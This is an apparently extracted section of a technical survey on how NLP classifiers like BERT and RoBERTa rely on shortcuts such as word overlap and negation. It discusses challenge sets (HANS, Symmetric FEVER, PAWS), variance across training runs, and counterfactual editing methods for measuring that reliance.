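| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
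| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. / The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues kept the three sets of examples separate, so no overlap example also fits one of the narrower rules.

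For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template has the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", with the last three words as the hypothesis. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 30,000 pairs. The vocabulary is small, and they chose it so that every noun makes a plausible subject or object. Otherwise a classifier could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without comparing it to the premise. They also avoided verbs that a classifier trained on MultiNLI would have had little chance to learn in the relevant construction.

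HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the difference between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A prediction of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment. Half the pairs are entailed, so a classifier that always follows the heuristics scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. All four got at least 93% of the aligned pairs right for every heuristic. The table gives their accuracy on the conflicting pairs.

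| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, lexical overlap | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, which reads words in sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which uses a parse tree | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

### Symmetric FEVER: four pairs from one

Schuster and colleagues designed their Symmetric Test Set so that a classifier gains nothing from cues in the claim. According to *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020), the set covers only claims that a single sentence of evidence supports or refutes. For each original pair of claim and evidence, annotators wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence, each of which reverses the verdict when swapped in for the original. Pairing each claim with each evidence sentence gives four pairs, as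 in this invented example.

| | Evidence 1: "Her only album came out in 2010." | Evidence 2: "Her only album came out in 2014." |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A: "She did not release an album in 2010." | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| Claim B: "She released an album in 2010." | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

A claim-only classifier gives the same answer across each row. If it learned from FEVER that "did not" goes with REFUTES, it gets the first pair for claim A right and the second wrong. If it answers SUPPORTS, it gets the first wrong and the second right. It therefore scores exactly 50%, whatever cues it has learned. A classifier trained on all three FEVER labels can score lower, since NOT ENOUGH INFO is wrong for every pair. The same argument applies down the columns to an evidence-only classifier.

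This design has a large effect. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that, on the original data without the NOT ENOUGH INFO examples, a claim-only RoBERTa reached 79.1%, compared with 92.2% for a RoBERTa given both the claim and the evidence.

The pairing also makes the score easy to interpret. For each claim, a classifier gets both pairs right, one right or neither. If $b$ is the share of claims with both right and $w$ the share with both wrong, then

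$$b - w = 2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1$$

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that a BERT model trained on FEVER in the standard way scored 85.6% on the original development set and 55.1% on the symmetric one. The share of claims for which the model got both pairs right was therefore only about 10 percentage points higher than the share for which it got both wrong.

Debiasing methods considerably raise accuracy on the symmetric set. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) combined BERT with a claim-only model during training, so that BERT gained less from learning the claim cues, and accuracy rose by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports that accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% on the symmetric set and fell by 1.5 points on the original set.

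### PAWS: swapped words and back-translation

*PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words. One of the paper's examples is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

The sentence pairs in PAWS were made in two ways. The first swaps words within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result natural, as *ParaFusion* (2024) describes. Swaps often change the meaning, so a set made only this way would contain few duplicates, and a classifier could do well by always answering "not duplicate". The second, back-translation, translates a sentence into another language and back, which supplied pairs that keep the meaning and most of the words but change their order. Human raters then judged whether the sentences were fluent and whether they were paraphrases.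 *ParaFusion* describes the labelled portion of PAWS as high quality but warns that a considerable portion of the rest is noisy.

PAWS has one part based on QQP questions and another based on Wikipedia. The QQP part, PAWS-QQP, is the closer match for a classifier trained on QQP. Tu and colleagues used a test set of 677 pairs from it. One pair consists of the question "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped.

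Zhang and colleagues found that leading models trained on existing datasets got less than 40% of PAWS right. Whether that is worse than chance depends on the balance of labels. Tu and colleagues quote an accuracy of 33.5% for BERT on PAWS-QQP. If BERT got every duplicate right, duplicates make up at most 33.5% of that set. Always answering "duplicate" would then score at most 33.5%, and always answering "not duplicate" would score at least 66.5%.

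### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Tu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on MultiNLI and QQP and averaged each score over five runs. The first row shows a BERT-base network trained from random weights.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
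| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Larger models and more pretraining text helped a lot on HANS but made little difference on PAWS-QQP, where the network without pretraining did better than BERT-base.

The first two rows also show that a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on the heuristics. The network with random weights falls 18 points from MultiNLI to HANS, while BERT-base falls 22. The first network drops less only because its MultiNLI accuracy was lower, and its HANS score is already at the level of always answering "entailment". The drop also subtracts a two-label accuracy from a three-label one. Comparing the aligned and conflicting halves of HANS is more informative.

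Ravuru and Srivastava published newer HANS scores in August 2026. With standard training, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74.5%. They chose these older models because previous research had established which shortcuts each one uses. Half of the HANS pairs are aligned, so the overall scores understate the difference between the models on conflicting pairs. If both models get 97% of the aligned pairs right, BERT gets about 8% of the conflicting pairs right and RoBERTa about 52%. The best debiasing method they tried raised BERT's overall score by 12.6 points to 65.0%, still well below RoBERTa's score without debiasing.

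RoBERTa's score is almost the same as in 2020, as expected with the same model and training data. BERT's score is ten points lower than in the table above. Training length may explain part of the difference. Tu and colleagues trained for twenty passes through the data and found that accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass, although accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three. McCoy and colleagues' BERT, which was trained for less time, scored about 54% on HANS.

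### A few hundred conflicting training examples

MultiNLI contains some pairs like the conflicting ones in HANS, and Tu and colleagues found that pretraining improves HANS scores because pretrained models learn more from these pairs. Another possible explanation is that models learn during pretraining that word order matters.

Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs in the MultiNLI training set whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, about 0.2% of the set. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, perhaps because they matched words differently. In QQP, Tu and colleagues found 247 non-duplicate pairs in which both questions contain the same words, or 0.07%.

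To test whether these pairs matter, they removed non-entailed MultiNLI pairs from the training set, starting with the highest-overlap pairs, and retrained the models. After they removed 6.4% of these counterexamples, most of the pretrained models scored near 50% on HANS, no better than networks without pretraining. Removing an equal number of random examples did not have this effect. General knowledge of English was therefore not enough to make the models use word order in this task.

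When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with several related datasets, its PAWS-QQP score rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed 228 non-duplicates with complete overlap from the 364,000 QQP pairs, and the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered the score by only 1.6 points. Most of the gain from the additional datasets therefore came from better use of those 228 non-duplicates.

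Some patterns need more examples than others. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 HANS pairs and on the same number of PAWS-QQP pairs. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but none got much beyond 90% on PAWS-QQP. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words versus 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. A few hundred examples in QQP may be too few for a classifier to learn this kind of distinction.

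The kinds of conflicting examples also matter. About 85% of the 727 MultiNLI pairs fit the lexical-overlap heuristic but not the narrower ones. Pretrained models do best on this kind of pair. RoBERTa-base correctly classified 88.5% of the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, counting both aligned and conflicting ones, but only 63.9% of the subsequence pairs.

### How much the score depends on the training run

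Only 727 training pairs in MultiNLI conflict with the overlap rule, so a network that gets all of them wrong loses just 0.2 points of training accuracy. Which rule a network learns can then depend on chance, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the small classification layer on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

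| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, conflicting, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, conflicting, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, conflicting, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Subject and object exchanged | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The last row is one of the five templates in the lexical-overlap category. For pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", one run never gave the correct label, non-entailment, and another gave it two times out of three. On MultiNLI itself, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

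Accuracy on the conflicting lexical-overlap category had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, which is too large to be explained by the size of the test set. The category has 5,000 pairs, so the standard error of a 28% accuracy is about 0.6 points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later examined the same 100 networks and found that those that used grammar and those that matched words lie in separate low-loss regions of the parameter space. These appear to be two distinct solutions that MultiNLI accuracy doesn't distinguish.

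A single HANS score is therefore weak evidence about a model or a training method. Suppose researchers run two methods five times each on the conflicting lexical-overlap pairs, and the standard deviation is 12 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $12\sqrt{2/5} \approx 7.6$ points, so one method could easily score 10 points higher by luck. The overall HANS score varies less because it averages this category with five more stable ones. Its standard deviation was 3.4 points in Tu and colleagues' five BERT runs and 4.4 in Ravuru and Srivastava's three runs of their best debiased BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava's gain of 12.6 points is large compared with this variation, but differences of 2 or 3 points between methods could easily be due to chance.

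### Other reasons for a low score

A challenge set usually differs from the original data in ways other than the shortcut, so a low score on it doesn't by itself prove that a model uses the shortcut. Researchers commonly treat it as proof. For example, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference datasets, describes models that did much worse once the cues were gone and concludes that the models were relying on them.

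HANS sentences differ from most of MultiNLI, which includes letters, speeches and telephone conversations. Nearly all HANS sentences are about a few professions, and some are hard to read, such as "The senators paid in the office danced". When McCoy and colleagues asked people recruited online to label a sample, those people got 76% right, compared with 92% for people from the same platform on MultiNLI. Three linguists who didn't know the project got 97%, so the task is clearly possible, but part of any drop in accuracy from MultiNLI to HANS reflects harder sentences.

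The pattern of errors is better evidence of shortcut reliance than the drop in accuracy. The people recruited online did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, at 75% and 77%. For every heuristic, BERT got at least 95% of the entailed pairs right and at most 16% of the non-entailed pairs. If unusual sentences had only confused BERT, its accuracy should have fallen on both kinds of pairs. But BERT would also produce this pattern if it tended to answer "entailment" whenever a sentence looked unfamiliar, and HANS has no pairs with low overlap to rule this out.

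BERT doesn't follow the overlap rule consistently either. In McCoy and colleagues' original run, it rejected 39% of the non-entailed pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. It also accepted only 77% of the entailed pairs with "and". It apparently treats some constructions as exceptions, so "BERT uses lexical overlap" is only approximately true.

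The failure could also come from the model's design rather than its training data. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a test without a matching training set can only show what a model learned from its original data. Testing whether it could have learned more requires training it on suitable examples. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on PAWS to 85% by adding PAWS training data, although models unable to relate distant words still failed. BERT can therefore learn to use word order, but MultiNLI and QQP contain too few examples that require it.

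A high score after such training is hard to interpret too, because the templates contain their own regularities. McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the additional data. BERT correctly rejected every pair with subject and object exchanged, even though it had not trained on that template. But it now also rejected every *entailed* passive, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". It had classified all of these correctly before. The additional data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

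Symmetric FEVER controls for cues in the claim, but a rough calculation suggests that its low scores may have other causes as well. If BERT uses the evidence correctly on some share of the original examples and only matches the claim-only baseline's 61.7% accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy of 85.6% implies that this share is about 62%. If it used the evidence equally often on the symmetric set and got half of the remaining pairs right, it would score 81%, but it scores 55%.

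The symmetric set has no NOT ENOUGH INFO pairs, which may explain part of the difference, because irrelevant evidence is probably easy to recognise. Remembered facts may also contribute, since the rewritten evidence often contradicts Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pretraining data. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching* treats the set as a test of how a system handles changes to Wikipedia sentences. A classifier that relies on remembered facts instead of the evidence fails at the task as FEVER defines it, but this is a different fault from reacting to "did not".

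Tu and colleagues found that accuracy on PAWS-QQP falls as sentences get longer and their grammar more complex. This suggests that both the difficulty of the sentences and models' reliance on word overlap keep scores low.

### Tests that nobody built against a shortcut

Many papers test on another existing dataset for the same task instead of building a challenge set, on the assumption that a model that relies on shortcuts will do badly there. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption for question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a passage of text.

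They ranked models trained on SQuAD by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and then by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation set into questions that a shortcut can solve and questions that it can't, and calculated the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. This is close to comparing aligned and conflicting groups.

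The table shows how well the accuracy ranking for each dataset agrees with the average ranking by shortcut reliance. The measure is Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of model pairs in the same order.

| Test data | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
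| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD validation set | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

Three of the five datasets did only slightly better than plain accuracy on SQuAD, and the other two did much worse. A researcher who picked the model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could end up with one that relies on shortcuts 23% more, on average, than the least reliant model.

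One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on each of the other datasets and tested them for the SQuAD shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on these shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut that works in both datasets can raise the score on the new one instead of lowering it. Shared shortcuts can't explain everything, though, because TriviaQA was also the best of the five for ranking models.

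These results cast doubt on claims that a classifier is free of shortcuts because it did well on a second dataset, especially if crowd workers wrote both datasets under similar instructions, as with SNLI and MultiNLI. The results don't count against HANS or Symmetric FEVER, whose designers made sure that the shortcut fails.

### When challenge sets and group accuracy agree

Group accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on a challenge set should agree if they measure the same shortcut and the examples that conflict with it are alike in both sets. Tu and colleagues' results on MultiNLI fit this description. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed development pairs with at least 80% word overlap rose until about the tenth pass through the training data, as did its accuracy on HANS, so either measure would have shown that longer training helps. Average accuracy had stopped rising by about the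 fifth pass.

Results on FEVER are also broadly consistent. BERT correctly classifies about half of the supported claims that contain a negation in the original test set, and 55% of the pairs in the symmetric set. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the first figure covers only one family of cues, while the second covers anything in the claim that predicts the label.

The usual worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI predicts HANS accuracy poorly because its groups are based on negation words. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with SCER, which penalises the use of negation, and the model scored 59.6% on HANS, about 7 points higher than with standard training. Paranjape and colleagues, however, found that training with Group DRO on the negation groups lowered accuracy on the worst overlap group. Ravuru and Srivastava prefer HANS for comparing debiasing methods. Several of those methods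 train on negation features, so a test on negation groups would measure little more than whether they had met their training objective.

The two measures can also disagree about the same shortcut if natural conflicting examples contain a second cue. McCoy and colleagues found 261 pairs in MultiNLI that conflict with the word-overlap shortcut, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could learn to answer "contradiction" for such pairs and use word overlap everywhere else. It would then get about half of the conflicting pairs right but still fail on HANS, where the negation rule doesn't help.

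Sometimes the original test set has too few examples that conflict with the shortcut for any comparison. At the rates Tu and colleagues counted, the 9,815 pairs in the MultiNLI development set would include about 18 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, and 10,000 QQP pairs would include about 7 non-duplicates with identical words. An accuracy of 50% on 18 pairs has a standard error of 12 points, as large as the standard deviation across the 100 BERT runs on the corresponding HANS category.

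## Editing the suspected feature in a text

Group accuracies and challenge sets compare a classifier's results on different texts, and the texts on which a shortcut fails may be harder for other reasons. Researchers can avoid this comparison by changing the suspected feature in a text without changing the correct label, then running the classifier on both versions. If the output changes, the edit caused the change, but the feature may not have caused it if the edit also altered something else.

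### Flip rate and probability shift

Suppose $N$ texts contain the feature. Let $x_i$ be an original text, $x_i'$ the version without the feature, and $y_k$ the label that the shortcut points to. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the classifier's label changes, and the *probability shift* is the average change in the probability it gives to $y_k$:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')], \qquad \overline{\Delta p} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p(y_k\mid x_i')-p(y_k\mid x_i)\big)$$

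A negative shift means that removing the feature lowered the classifier's probability for $y_k$. The average shift and the flip rate can disagree. An edit that lowers a comment's probability of being toxic from 60% to 45% flips the label at a threshold of 50%, but an equally large fall from 98% to 83% does not. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average, while the flip rate counts flips in both directions. A classifier that gives every text the same probabilities scores zero on both measures, so neither is very informative without the classifier's accuracy.

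Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, measure how much editing the shortcut shifts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They assume that the shortcut is independent of the rest of the text given the label, that the classifier has learned the training probabilities exactly, and that the editor changes only the shortcut. The edit then shifts the log-odds of every text by the same amount. For a feature that is either present or absent, that amount is the logarithm of the odds ratio between feature and label in the training data.

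This gives a rough benchmark for probability shifts. If the odds ratio is $r$, removing the feature can lower the probability by at most $(\sqrt r-1)/(\sqrt r+1)$. For identity mentions and toxicity in CivilComments, where the odds ratio is about 2.3, the maximum is 20.5 percentage points. A much larger average shift would mean that the classifier exaggerates the association or that the edits also removed something else.

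### Counterfactual invariance, and two edits

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the ideal behaviour. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the output, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and all else had stayed fixed. A classifier is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

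apart from cases with probability zero. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", for example, should leave the output of a sentiment classifier unchanged.

The harmless comment "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses" allows a similar test. It remains harmless if "Muslim" replaces "Christian." If a classifier gave the first version a 12% probability of being toxic and the second 41%, its label would stay the same, but the probability would depend on which religion the comment names. Some swaps may also change whether a comment is toxic, because an insult may depend on a stereotype about one group.

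Negation is harder to remove without changing the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the contradicting hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Deleting "not" turns the contradiction into an entailment, so a classifier that gives both versions the same label must get one wrong. An editor could remove the negation and keep the label by writing "The differential will stay the same", but if the classifier's prediction changes, it may be reacting to the new words rather than to the missing negation.

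Nobody observes the text an author would have written with a different $Z$. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived the conditions an invariant classifier must satisfy on observed data, which depend on how the data arose. If the label came first and shaped the text, as in MultiNLI, the classifier's outputs must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label, which supports comparing groups that share a label.

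A different condition can apply if people labelled the text after reading it, as with CivilComments. When $Z$ and the label are associated only because of a common cause, an invariant classifier's outputs must be independent of $Z$ across all examples taken together. The two conditions generally conflict, so an analyst who picks the wrong one may penalise an invariant classifier. Even a classifier that satisfies the right condition may not be invariant, because the condition concerns distributions and the outputs for individual texts could still change with $Z$.

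### Edits that language models write and check

Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* searches for shortcuts automatically, then edits texts to test whether a classifier depends on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns, writing each as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For example, the line for negation in a MultiNLI hypothesis checks for any of 21 words, including "not", "never" and "don't".

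For MultiNLI this produced 625 candidates. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checked the code against examples, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. The program then merged near-duplicates, which left 172 candidates. Each had to pass Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a feature and a label would be this strongly associated by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5% and required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They repeated the test on the 30% of examples they had held back. They kept the ten remaining candidates with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and precision.

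In tests before any editing, both BERT and RoBERTa gave the wrong label significantly more often when a feature pointed to it than when that feature was absent. This was true for all ten features, so group comparisons alone would have suggested that both models use all ten.

GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the feature while keeping the relation between the sentences. The Python code checked that the feature was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o got feedback and tried again, up to a fixed limit. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a feature as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test gave $p<0.01$. The paired test compares each text with its own edited version, so differences in difficulty between texts don't affect the comparison.

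The table describes the features by what their code checks.

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 50% of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
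| One of 21 negation words in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in exactly one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
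| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

The shifts appear to be specific to BERT, since RoBERTa's were under 3 points for the three features that only BERT used. For each model, all three training runs led to the same conclusions about which features it used.

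BERT thus uses nine of the ten features and RoBERTa six, but these counts overstate the number of separate shortcuts because many of the features are similar. Three measure overlap, one measures length, and six are variations on negative or absolute words. The results still add to worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, which usually depends on only four negation words, by showing that both models also react to a much longer list that includes "not".

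Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in principle, but this feature is a poor example because the test failed to confirm that BERT uses it, which doesn't show that BERT ignores it. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and they put the test's power at 0.34, so it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. BERT's shift, relative to its variation between pairs, was 0.32 standard deviations for this feature and about 0.28 for the 21 negation words, which passed easily with 421 pairs. With the same effect and 80 pairs, the feature in the last row would have passed too. It is also nearly a special case of the feature in the row above, which BERT does use.

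The difference between the two models on the same edited pairs is better evidence of shortcut reliance. When the edits removed "no" or "none" from hypotheses whose premise contained a word like "is", BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 6.8 points and RoBERTa's hardly changed. If the edits had changed the correct labels, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen too, since it is the more accurate model.

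### What the edits changed besides the feature

One of Ravuru and Srivastava's examples shows that a single edit can change several features. The premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis says that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". It still contradicts the premise, and the code confirms that the edit removed four features, including negation in the hypothesis.

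But "cannot" is also a negation, and it passes only because the list contains "can't" and not "cannot". If BERT treats the two words alike, this edit will understate BERT's reliance on negation. Any shift that does occur counts towards every feature the edit removed, so the same fall in probability can count as evidence for four features. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and describe the measured shift as an upper bound on the contribution of a single feature. Strictly, it is an upper bound only if all the removed features push the output in the same direction.

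The problem is more serious on CivilComments, where the same procedure again produced ten features. Six of them contain identity words and together cover six of the eight identities recorded in *WILDS*, although GPT-4o never saw the identity tags. Male and female may be missing because of the statistical filter, since the toxic shares in the training data imply odds ratios of about 1.3 for mentions of women and 1.4 for men, below the cut-off of 1.5. A seventh feature concerns racism and sexism as topics, and the other three are frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot".

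When the edits removed features jointly, all ten features passed for both models. For the six identity features, BERT's probability of toxicity fell by 43 to 52 points, far more than Matton and colleagues' model implies. Mentions of Black people have an odds ratio of about 3.9 with toxicity, so removing them should lower the probability by at most 33 points. BERT may exaggerate the association, but much of the fall probably came from other words that the edits removed.

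Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version of the test on CivilComments that removed one feature and kept the others. Interjections, which had produced a 24-point shift for BERT under joint editing, no longer passed ($p=0.068$), but the other nine features passed. An average shift from joint edits is therefore weak evidence about any single feature, and passing the stricter test is much better evidence.

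To check the labels, a graduate-level reviewer examined 100 accepted edits, five for each of the twenty features. The original label was still correct in 94 of them (45 of 50 on MultiNLI and 49 of 50 on CivilComments). The five MultiNLI exceptions were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

Even a few failed edits matter when the shifts are small. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a clearly neutral pair, and a perfect classifier lowered its probability of contradiction from 95% to 5% on those pairs, its average shift would be −9 points without any shortcut. That is about as large as most of the shifts for contradiction in the table. Borderline failures should have a smaller effect, but five edits per feature are too few to estimate how much of each shift is due to failed edits. A control edit that rewrites as much of the text but leaves the feature in place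 would help to separate the effect of failed edits from reliance on the shortcut.

On CivilComments, a classifier's prediction can reasonably change even when an edit keeps the label. The label is a majority vote, so an edit could reduce the share of annotators who find a comment toxic from 90% to 55% without changing the label, and a good classifier should then become less certain. The largest shift, 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults, which probably does make many comments milder.

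Ravuru and Srivastava tested the procedure on sentiment as a control. The statistical filter selected words such as "excellent" and "worst" on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the twenty features occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them by the criteria above. The average shifts were 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this result because sentiment words express what the task is about.

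The test measures how much BERT depends on particular words when the meaning stays the same, so the result doesn't mean that BERT ignores "excellent". An edit that keeps a review positive has to express the praise another way, and BERT apparently detects it in the new wording. Insults are as much a part of toxicity as praise is of a positive review, yet removing them produced the largest shift on CivilComments, presumably because editors can rephrase praise at full strength more easily than insults.

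### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

These difficulties are worst for features that help determine the correct label. Joshi and colleagues describe such features with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that the correct label would change if the feature did, among examples that have the feature and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither:

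$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \mid X_i=x_i,\,Y=y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \mid X_i\neq x_i,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

Here $Y(\cdot)$ is the correct label after the intervention in brackets, and both probabilities are averages over the contexts in which the feature could occur. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if it isn't fully sufficient. They admit that this makes nearly every word spurious to some degree, so in practice they apply the term to features with low PS.

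Some of these features are irrelevant to the label. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" remains positive with any other director's name, so PS and PN are both low. Negation and word overlap have low PS but high PN. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap but also makes the pair neutral, and only a near-synonym would have kept the label.

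To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature with other words that fit the context, then labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks, an artificial feature they had added to MultiNLI hypotheses. They used only about 20 examples, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 isn't meaningful, but both values are clearly above 0.

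A good classifier should therefore react to negation and overlap and combine them correctly with the rest of the text. Ravuru and Srivastava treat both features as logically independent of the relation between the sentences, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. Their test can still be useful, because their edits are meant to express the same relation in other words. A large shift in the prediction after a faithful paraphrase is a fault even if negation is necessary for the label, whereas a flip after deleting "not" usually isn't a fault.

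For a necessary feature, the alternative is to keep the feature fixed and change the context until the label changes, as HANS does with overlap. But changing the context also introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs with accuracy on non-entailed MultiNLI pairs in which over 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

| Model | Non-entailed, HANS | Non-entailed, MultiNLI with high overlap |
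|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

They attribute the difference to constructions such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which are rare in MultiNLI. A model that fails on these may never have learned how "probably" affects an inference, which is a different fault from relying on overlap. But the MultiNLI pairs may make the models look better than they are, because many contain a second cue, such as a negation in only one sentence. A reasonable estimate of reliance on overlap lies between the two columns.

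Necessary features also limit what balanced data can achieve. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on MultiNLI pairs with high overlap, with the three labels equally common, so overlap did not predict the label. The model did much worse on pairs with low overlap, especially entailed ones. When they grouped pairs by exclamation marks instead, accuracy was about the same on pairs with and without the marks.

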